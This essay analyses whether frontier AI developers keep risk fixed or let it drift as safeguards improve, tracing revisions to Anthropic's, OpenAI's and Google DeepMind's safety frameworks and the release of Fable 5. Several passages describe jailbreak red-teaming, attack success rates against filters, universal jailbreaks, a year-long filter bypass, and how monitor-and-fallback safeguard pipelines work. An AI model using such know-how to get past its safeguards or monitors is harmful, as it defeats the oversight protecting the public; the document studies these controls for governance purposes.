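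A risk threshold could lead to a capability threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables somebody to cause an epidemic. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, and its filter stops 95% of them, so one gets through each year. The model's help can therefore raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by no more than 1 in 10,000. If the developer improves the filter to stop 99.5% of attempts, only one gets through every ten years. The model's help can then raise the chance of success by up to 1 in 1,000, so the developer can release a far more dangerous model without exceeding its limit.

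A numerical limit can therefore encourage the behaviour that risk homeostasis predicts. The developer doesn't have to take on risk up to the limit, but everyone in the company knows exactly how much more risk the limit allows. An additional duty to keep reducing risk even below the limit, like the one on British nuclear operators, would partly counter this.

Developers have their own objections to precise limits. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It has also found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid. These are good reasons not to let one estimate decide a release, but weaker reasons not to state a limit. The aviation limit is also based partly on guesswork. For example, it assumes that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic faults.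 An AI developer could state the risk it was willing to accept and publish its estimate as a wide range, so that outsiders could see how much of the range was above the limit.

Even so, AI risk is harder to estimate than the risk of a mechanical fault. Engineers can test thousands of identical valves to estimate how often they fail, but attackers actively look for ways around an AI system's safeguards, and a future model might too.

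### What the law requires

Governments have asked developers to set limits but have mostly not chosen the limits themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven discussed here, promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for risk tolerance, well over a year later, suggest that the companies mostly kept this promise with capability thresholds and general language.

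California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they review those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their limits vague, because it would be easier to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

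The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must describe and justify how they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable risk tiers, which they define by a model's capabilities and can supplement with risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

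OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows this pattern, with three tiers for cyberattacks. The top tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, which is defined in almost the same words. The May framework has no higher cyber tier, so OpenAI would seem to need a new one to comply with the Code. Any scale built from capabilities has this weakness. Once models reach the top, the developer has to extend the scale, and it does so knowing what its latest model can do.

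### Is there anything to aim at?

No framework calls for a developer to take more risk when it is below its limit, so none contains a target in Wilde's sense. Most of the limits are also too vague for a developer to aim just below them without first deciding what level of risk they allow.

A company could apply a consistent level of acceptable risk without stating a number. The same few people may judge one release after another, and could have a fairly stable sense of how much danger is too much. They may also have unpublished estimates. But outsiders couldn't tell a change in that sense from a change in the evidence, so they couldn't tell whether the company was keeping to a fixed target or gradually accepting more risk.

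The previous release is probably the most usable reference point. Once reviewers have approved a model, its developers know which evidence was enough and can aim to provide the same again. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. The European rules also allow comparison with earlier models, and OpenAI need not update its safety report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", though this only reduces paperwork and doesn't make the risk acceptable.

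However, following precedent would not by itself keep risk constant. If a developer approved each new model because its filters were as good as the last model's, risk would rise as the models became more capable. To hold risk steady, the developer would have to require safeguards to improve by about the right amount with each gain in capability. It would have to do this without a published measure of the risk or of how much improvement is needed.

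## Do the written limits stay put when they begin to bind?

A developer that aims for a fixed level of risk should keep its written limits fixed and adjust its releases to fit them. When a model comes close to a limit, the developer would delay the model, weaken it or build better safeguards. If it changes the limit instead, the risk it accepts probably depends on how much it would lose by staying within the limit.

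Some revisions are compatible with a fixed target, though. Most of the limits are capability thresholds, and a developer may learn that an ability is less dangerous than it feared, or find a filter that makes it less dangerous. It could then raise the threshold and run the same risk as before. The timing of a revision and the reason for it therefore matter. A developer with a fixed target could justify a revision by better evidence about the danger, but not by the cost of complying or the behaviour of rivals.

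### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

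The commitment had an exception from the beginning, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, covered any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. No release depended on this change at the time, but ordinary competition could now trigger the exception.

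In the same month, Anthropic reported several small breaches of its first policy, and in two cases it brought the rule closer to its practice. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version allowed six months between rounds. Its explanation for the change, that rushed tests are worse tests, is reasonable. Some tests in one area had also not been designed to show a required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before further scaling produced a dangerous ability. Anthropic said its current techniques couldn't predict such margins confidently, and amended the policy to note this. It judged that all the breaches posed minimal risk.

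Anthropic made the next change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard describes the kinds of thieves who must not be able to steal a model. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

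Anthropic called this a minor revision. Insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, since they may already have access to the systems holding the model. The company may have realised only as the release approached that its standard was unrealistic. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old standard on 22 May. If it wouldn't have, the old standard would have required Anthropic to delay the release or do more security work, and the revision removed that requirement.

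The rest of ASL-3 did constrain the company. Anthropic says it developed, to comply, increasingly accurate filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model had crossed the threshold. This is evidence that risk has some influence on releases.

### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic removed the language about acceptable levels, and with it the implied commitment to pause. It also moved its most demanding security standard, which would protect models against theft by hostile states, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

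Anthropic changed what it will do as models become more capable, but did not lower any existing safeguard. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main argument is that stopping alone might hardly reduce the total risk from AI, because the other frontier developers would continue. The risk might even rise, because less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the industry.

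Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, it had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. The research organisation RAND describes its top security level, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

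Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and that sufficient regulation was unlikely. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another argument for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would have severe consequences for the company.

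Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic admitted high risk in a report and justified going ahead. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself.

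They became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the commitment and then used the exception, it would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do, and they valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on.

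Anthropic's promise always had an exception, but many people read it as unconditional and Anthropic did not correct them. The exception covered far more in 2024 than in 2023, and by 2026 it was close to being the normal rule. Critics complained that Anthropic had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one. They are right that the promise became more conditional, though they overstate how firm it was at the start.

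The collective-action argument may well be correct, but a company that accepts it does not have a fixed target for its own risk. The argument implies that Anthropic should tolerate more risk from its own models when the alternative is falling behind, even if those models are no safer than the company had thought. A developer that weighs risk against benefit would do the same. The argument also omits a downside of staying in the race. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead makes it easier to pull other companies towards safer practices but "also accelerates the field".

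### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored the model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or lower.

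The April 2025 rewrite dropped the two lower levels and the score after safeguards. Since then, OpenAI has asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model at the High or Critical level of capability. The old rule required OpenAI to rate the remaining danger on a scale it had defined in advance, but the new one lets it approve the safeguards without such a rating. The two rules may still often give the same answer, because a good enough filter could bring a high score down to medium under the old one.

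OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Under the 2023 rule, its safeguards would have had to lower that rating by two levels. They may have been good enough, since Astra refused most forbidden requests in OpenAI's tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without a rating that accounts for the safeguards.

OpenAI rewrote the limit when it was close to binding. In February 2025, the company had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would make them High. In July, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and released it with stronger safeguards. The rewrite was well timed for OpenAI, but the old rule might have allowed this release too.

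Persuasion is a different case because the limit was not blocking any release. OpenAI's models had reached medium for persuasion but not high when the company stopped tracking it in April 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead handle the problem through its terms of use, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. OpenAI explained that the framework should cover severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and propaganda fits that description poorly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since brought back harmful manipulation.

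OpenAI has also tightened its rules when they were about to constrain it, so its standards do not always slip under pressure. In August 2026, around the time it paused a large training run, it announced that required safeguards would cover training as well as deployment. The run had exposed a gap in the April 2025 framework, which required safeguards during development only for Critical models.

### Two changes at Google DeepMind

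In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, Google DeepMind revised its framework to present its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The change attracted much less attention than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind had not reported that any model had reached one of its critical capability levels, so it didn't need the change to release a particular model.

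In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. Because the two companies have similar products and the dangers are similar, their opposite moves look more like disagreement about which harms belong in a framework than a general retreat from a limit that had become inconvenient.

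### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the best test of whether written limits stay fixed, because the company repeatedly redefined the threshold as its models approached it, and then announced that it had met the threshold.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its existing AI R&D threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. A model would cross the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause AI progress to accelerate dramatically, for example to two years of 2018–2024 progress in one. Anthropic would then need at least enough security to stop hostile states from stealing the model.

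On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, kept only the one for dramatic acceleration, and turned the duty to write an affirmative case into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to be crossed. It did much of what the old rule would have required, but it removed the rule just as it was becoming harder to show that the rule didn't apply.

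Readers then noticed that the new wording could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, and said that this didn't significantly change the policy. The two readings differ greatly, as Cotra's argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows.

Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each normally triples the effective resources behind a company's models every year, which gives the ninefold growth in Anthropic's own example. If computing power still only triples, reaching 81-fold growth in a year requires a 27-fold gain from better methods, or three years' worth of improvement in one. Cotra also assumes, as a simplification, that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding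 better methods. In her formula, the speed of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed without more computing power takes nine times as much labour.

She estimates a range of four to nine times. By this estimate, researchers could become several times as productive before Anthropic reached its threshold. The other reading would have put the threshold at two times. Anthropic says it meant the harder test all along.

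By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) had changed the comparison as well. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If so, the new baseline is faster than the 2018–2024 average, and the threshold is harder to reach. But the threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects the doubling, so it can take effect earlier.

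### METR's estimate and the November determination

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR based its published estimate mainly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

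Because the threshold is exactly 2, these choices can determine whether a model is judged to have crossed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published results as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

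Outsiders can't settle this question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny also reports that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have shown whether a company that is speeding up also devotes more computing power to safety.

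Anthropic's statements changed quickly. In a filing for its stock-market listing on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, five days after METR's assessment, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

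The announcement had little visible effect at first. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate statement on Anthropic's website, and the company was still "evaluating the implications". At this threshold, the policy calls for more security research, record-keeping and testing, but doesn't require a pause. Anthropic had already finished some of the planned work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule.

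The policy in force a year earlier would have required Anthropic to protect against theft by hostile states at a similar level of acceleration, and committed it to pause if it couldn't. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that he had already called for a slower pace in September. METR's data end too soon after that to show whether Anthropic itself slowed down.

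The episode supports Anthropic's argument about honesty. The company announced that it had met the threshold despite considerable uncertainty, once doing so no longer had serious consequences for it. However, a threshold that a company can cross without changing its plans much is a warning sign rather than a limit. A developer with a fixed risk target needs something that makes it hold back.

### Gradual acceptance or bad drafting?

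In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines how an organisation's standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing, and managers went ahead.

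Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed the rules and recorded what they did. Each decision seemed reasonable because they compared it with the previous one, and every safe return seemed to confirm they were right. If her account applies to AI developers, we would expect a series of small revisions, mostly in one direction, that each look modest compared with the previous version.

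A more innocent explanation is that developers wrote the early thresholds badly. In 2023, nobody had experience writing such rules, and companies had to guess which abilities would matter and how to test for them. If so, revisions would be corrections, and we would expect them to tighten some thresholds, loosen others, and make the rules clearer.

| Revision | Direction | Was a limit close to constraining the developer? |
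|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Looser: wider exception, fewer rounds of tests | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Looser: safeguards may depend on rivals | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Tighter: new threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser: persuasion dropped, safeguards may depend on rivals | Yes for biology, no for persuasion |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Looser: more insiders excluded | Yes |
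| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tighter: manipulation added | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Yes for AI research |
| Anthropic, by July 2026 | Mixed: faster baseline, but expectations count | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Tighter: safeguards during training | Yes |

Some revisions tightened the limits and others loosened them. But of the five made when a model was close to a limit, only OpenAI's in August 2026 was clearly a tightening, and it followed an incident that had exposed the gap. Five is a small sample, and deciding what counts as "close" takes judgement. Companies also learn most about a threshold when their models approach it, so even honest corrections would tend to come then.

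Bad drafting explains many of the changes in definitions, but not the changes in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Automating "an entry-level researcher" is hard to test, and two readings of the same sentence about AI progress set very different bars. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also notes that Anthropic's thresholds have moved from simple statements to more specific ones. But Anthropic could have replaced AI R&D-4 with a clearer test and kept the duty to write an affirmative case. It could also have clarified when it would pause. Instead, it made those duties conditional or optional because it thought they were too burdensome to meet alone.

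Normalization of deviance doesn't fit version 3.0 well either. Anthropic argued for the change in public and acknowledged that it was giving up an important commitment, while the engineers in Vaughan's study came to see damaged seals as normal. Openness alone doesn't rule out normalization, since the shuttle engineers also documented their decisions and went through formal reviews. But a company that openly says competition has made its old standard too great a disadvantage is making a deliberate trade-off. Vaughan's account fits the smaller changes better, such as the longer gap between tests and the exclusion of more insiders. Anthropic found that the late tests had posed minimal risk and called the exclusion minor, and each time it adopted a rule it could more easily meet.

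## When safeguards improve, do more capable systems follow?

OpenAI said in its early years that better safeguards had let it relax its limits. In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, the language model it had launched in 2020, and said that progress on safety had made wider access possible. In September 2022, after improving its filters, it began to let people edit photographs of real faces with its image generator, DALL·E 2.

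Training from human feedback is harder to interpret. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In early 2022, OpenAI presented it as a way to make models more truthful and less toxic, and that November the company released ChatGPT, which depended on it. But the training also made models much more useful. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company would release more after such an advance even if safety had never held it back.

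Filters are better evidence because a filter by itself only makes a product less useful. If a company improves its filter and then releases a more capable model, the improvement may well have made the release possible.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners, along with more than 40 further organisations, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

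Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic wrote that the policy had not required it to restrict the model. The company therefore restricted the model more than its written limits required. It also said in advance that it would change its mind if new safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Protection against misuse for hacking |
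|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Restricted access |
| Mid-April | Opus 4.7 | Everyone | First automatic blocks, on a less capable model |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | Restricted access |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | Much stronger blocks; flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Fable 5, after a suspension | Everyone | Stricter blocks |
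| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone | Users may look for software flaws but not build attacks on them |

Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, but released the same model with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which decides whether to block it. If that system blocks it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that this switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

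A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards it needed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

Anthropic can't have built the safeguards in a week, since outside testers were already attacking them. More likely, it accepted less precise safeguards. In its earlier announcement, Anthropic had said that safeguards should be both strong and precise, but Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked most questions about biology and chemistry and a good deal of routine security work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by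 weeks or months. Launching with imprecise filters was a fairly safe way to avoid that delay, because they mainly inconvenience users, whereas weak filters endanger everyone else.

### How strong were the safeguards?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It could send up to 400 messages and start again whenever a filter blocked it. With the models' ordinary safeguards in place, it completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5.

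Human attackers in a public competition also had little success, making about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most kinds of forbidden task at once. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, and they couldn't fully automate their attacks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5. Within hours they got it to answer single questions about hacking, and after about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. When Anthropic released the model, they had not reliably got it to complete a long attack.

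To see what this meant for the public, compare Fable 5 with the model that people could already use. In a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model behind Fable 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time. Suppose that an attacker gets past each model's safeguards as often as the automated attacker did. The chance of a working attack is then

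*Opus 4.8: 0.57 × 8.8% ≈ 5.0%*

*Fable 5: 0.05 × 88.4% ≈ 4.4%*

By this calculation, an attacker would do about as well with either model. The close match is partly luck, because the two tests used different tasks. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen anyone get past the safeguards on its live system. If attackers succeeded there 1% of the time, the figure for Fable 5 would be 0.9%. If they succeeded 20% of the time, it would be about 18%, more than three times the figure for Opus 4.8.

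Anthropic made a similar comparison and concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which would answer most of the flagged requests. Anthropic therefore seems to have used its previous public model as the standard for acceptable risk.

Anthropic could have put the new safeguards on Opus 4.8 and released nothing stronger. In the calculation above, this would have cut the chance of a working attack from 5.0% to 0.4%. Instead, it kept Opus 4.8 available with its ordinary safeguards and added Fable 5. The public got a stronger model rather than a reduction in risk, so the offset share is about 1.

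That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which probably would not have built such burdensome filters for a model it thought didn't need them. In Wilde's theory, a safety gain comes first and bolder behaviour follows, but Anthropic built the safeguards so that it could release a stronger model. Without the planned release, there might have been no safety gain.

### Would Fable 5 have come out anyway?

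There is good evidence that the safeguards affected the launch date. Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the company had a model of this class long before the public did. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the problem. A company would be unlikely to do this unless the problem was delaying something valuable.

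But other things changed between April and June. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking and repairing flaws took longer than finding them, so some remained unfixed, but some of the easiest targets were probably gone.

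Cost may also have mattered. Anthropic charged its partners $25 for every million tokens, or pieces of text, that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. The prices for Fable 5 were $10 and $50. Even with this cheaper model, Anthropic was unsure it would have enough computing capacity, so it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. A general release of Mythos Preview in April might have been impractical even if the model had been harmless.

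Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Once they did, Anthropic would have lost customers by withholding its own model from the public, and withholding it would have protected fewer people. A general release was therefore likely eventually, and the safeguards probably determined when it happened more than whether it happened.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

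Anthropic's policy did require the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The company released the model on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which included tighter security and filters meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial before the release, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon with Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, and released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them on the same day.

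Earlier that year, Anthropic had published results from testing the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 10,000 simulated attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because these tests used an older model, they are only a rough guide to how well the filters worked on Opus 4.

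There is no clear sign that Anthropic held Opus 4 back for the filters, since a working version of them existed more than three months before the model's release. Without adequate protections, Anthropic's policy would have called for a delay, although its exception for competition from less careful rivals might have allowed the company to release the model anyway.

When a policy requires a safeguard before a release, the safeguard will precede the stronger model whether the company treats its accepted level of risk as a ceiling or a target. But if safeguards push risk below that level, only a company with a target has to take on more risk to return to it.

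Anthropic doesn't appear to have used better safeguards as room to release more capable models after May 2025. It worked on reducing its filters' mistakes, and in September it reported that they wrongly flagged about half as many harmless requests as in May. It went on to release several stronger models under the same ASL-3 standard, but it had been improving its models before the filters existed. For Fable 5, it extended the filters from a narrow set of questions about biological weapons to most of biology and chemistry because, it said, its models had become better at practical scientific work and it was worried about well-resourced attackers. The extension looks more like an effort to stop risk from rising than a use of spare protection.

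Safeguards can also be weaker in practice than in tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that some conversations from outside firms that supplied human feedback had bypassed its biological filters for almost a year. The company's systems had treated these conversations as internal use. They involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thought the main lesson was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. A company that relied on the test results during that year would have overestimated its protection, and so might have accepted more risk than it intended.

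### OpenAI's first release with High biological safeguards

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

OpenAI's main new safeguard had two stages. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a slower AI model then judged whether the answers were dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96% of the material it was looking for and the second caught 84%. Since the system stopped an answer only if both stages flagged it, it could stop at most 84% of dangerous answers. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and could ban suspicious users. While testing the system, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks.

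OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards for a model rated High, so this release is also consistent with either a ceiling or a target for risk. OpenAI would probably have released some version of the product that summer anyway. It already sold one tool that operated a web browser and another that wrote research reports, and ChatGPT agent combined them. Few customers wanted it for advanced biology. If the filters had failed, OpenAI could have blocked nearly all questions on the subject, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.

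Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including free users. As with ChatGPT agent, it treated the version that reasons before answering as High in biology and protected it with similar safeguards. OpenAI had already built these for ChatGPT agent, so reusing them took little extra work. Safeguards can therefore make further releases easier even if nobody is aiming for a particular level of risk. But GPT-5 had been in preparation for a long time, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have abandoned it just because it lacked a biology filter.

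### Relaxing the rules

A developer can also use up a safety gain without building a stronger model, by letting people do more with the one it has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something like this on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. Now that the company had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, he said, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a version with more personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

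Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. It also estimated that 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. In November, it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer and offered a choice of tones. OpenAI delayed erotica beyond December because it wanted to get better at estimating users' ages first.

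OpenAI had tightened ChatGPT's restrictions after reports that the chatbot was harming vulnerable people, then relaxed them once it thought it had dealt with the problem. Homeostasis would produce movement in both directions, but so would weighing harm against complaints from users, many of whom had said the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much harm relaxing the restrictions added, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it offset a small part of the safety improvement or all of it.

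Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 show why fewer refusals don't always mean more risk. In August 2026, it introduced a new biology filter that sent about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model. Most of the reduction came from everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. If the new filter stops dangerous requests as reliably as the old one did, users benefit greatly without added risk to the public. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and those about sensitive research, but the announcement gives no figures for how many each version missed.

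According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model released the following month had the strongest hacking abilities of any the company had released, and people could now use the public version to look for flaws in software. Anthropic described the result both as 60% fewer "false positives" and as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because allowing a request that was previously forbidden changes the rule rather than correcting a mistake, so the earlier intervention was not a false positive. The company acknowledged that the new permission accounted for part of the drop.

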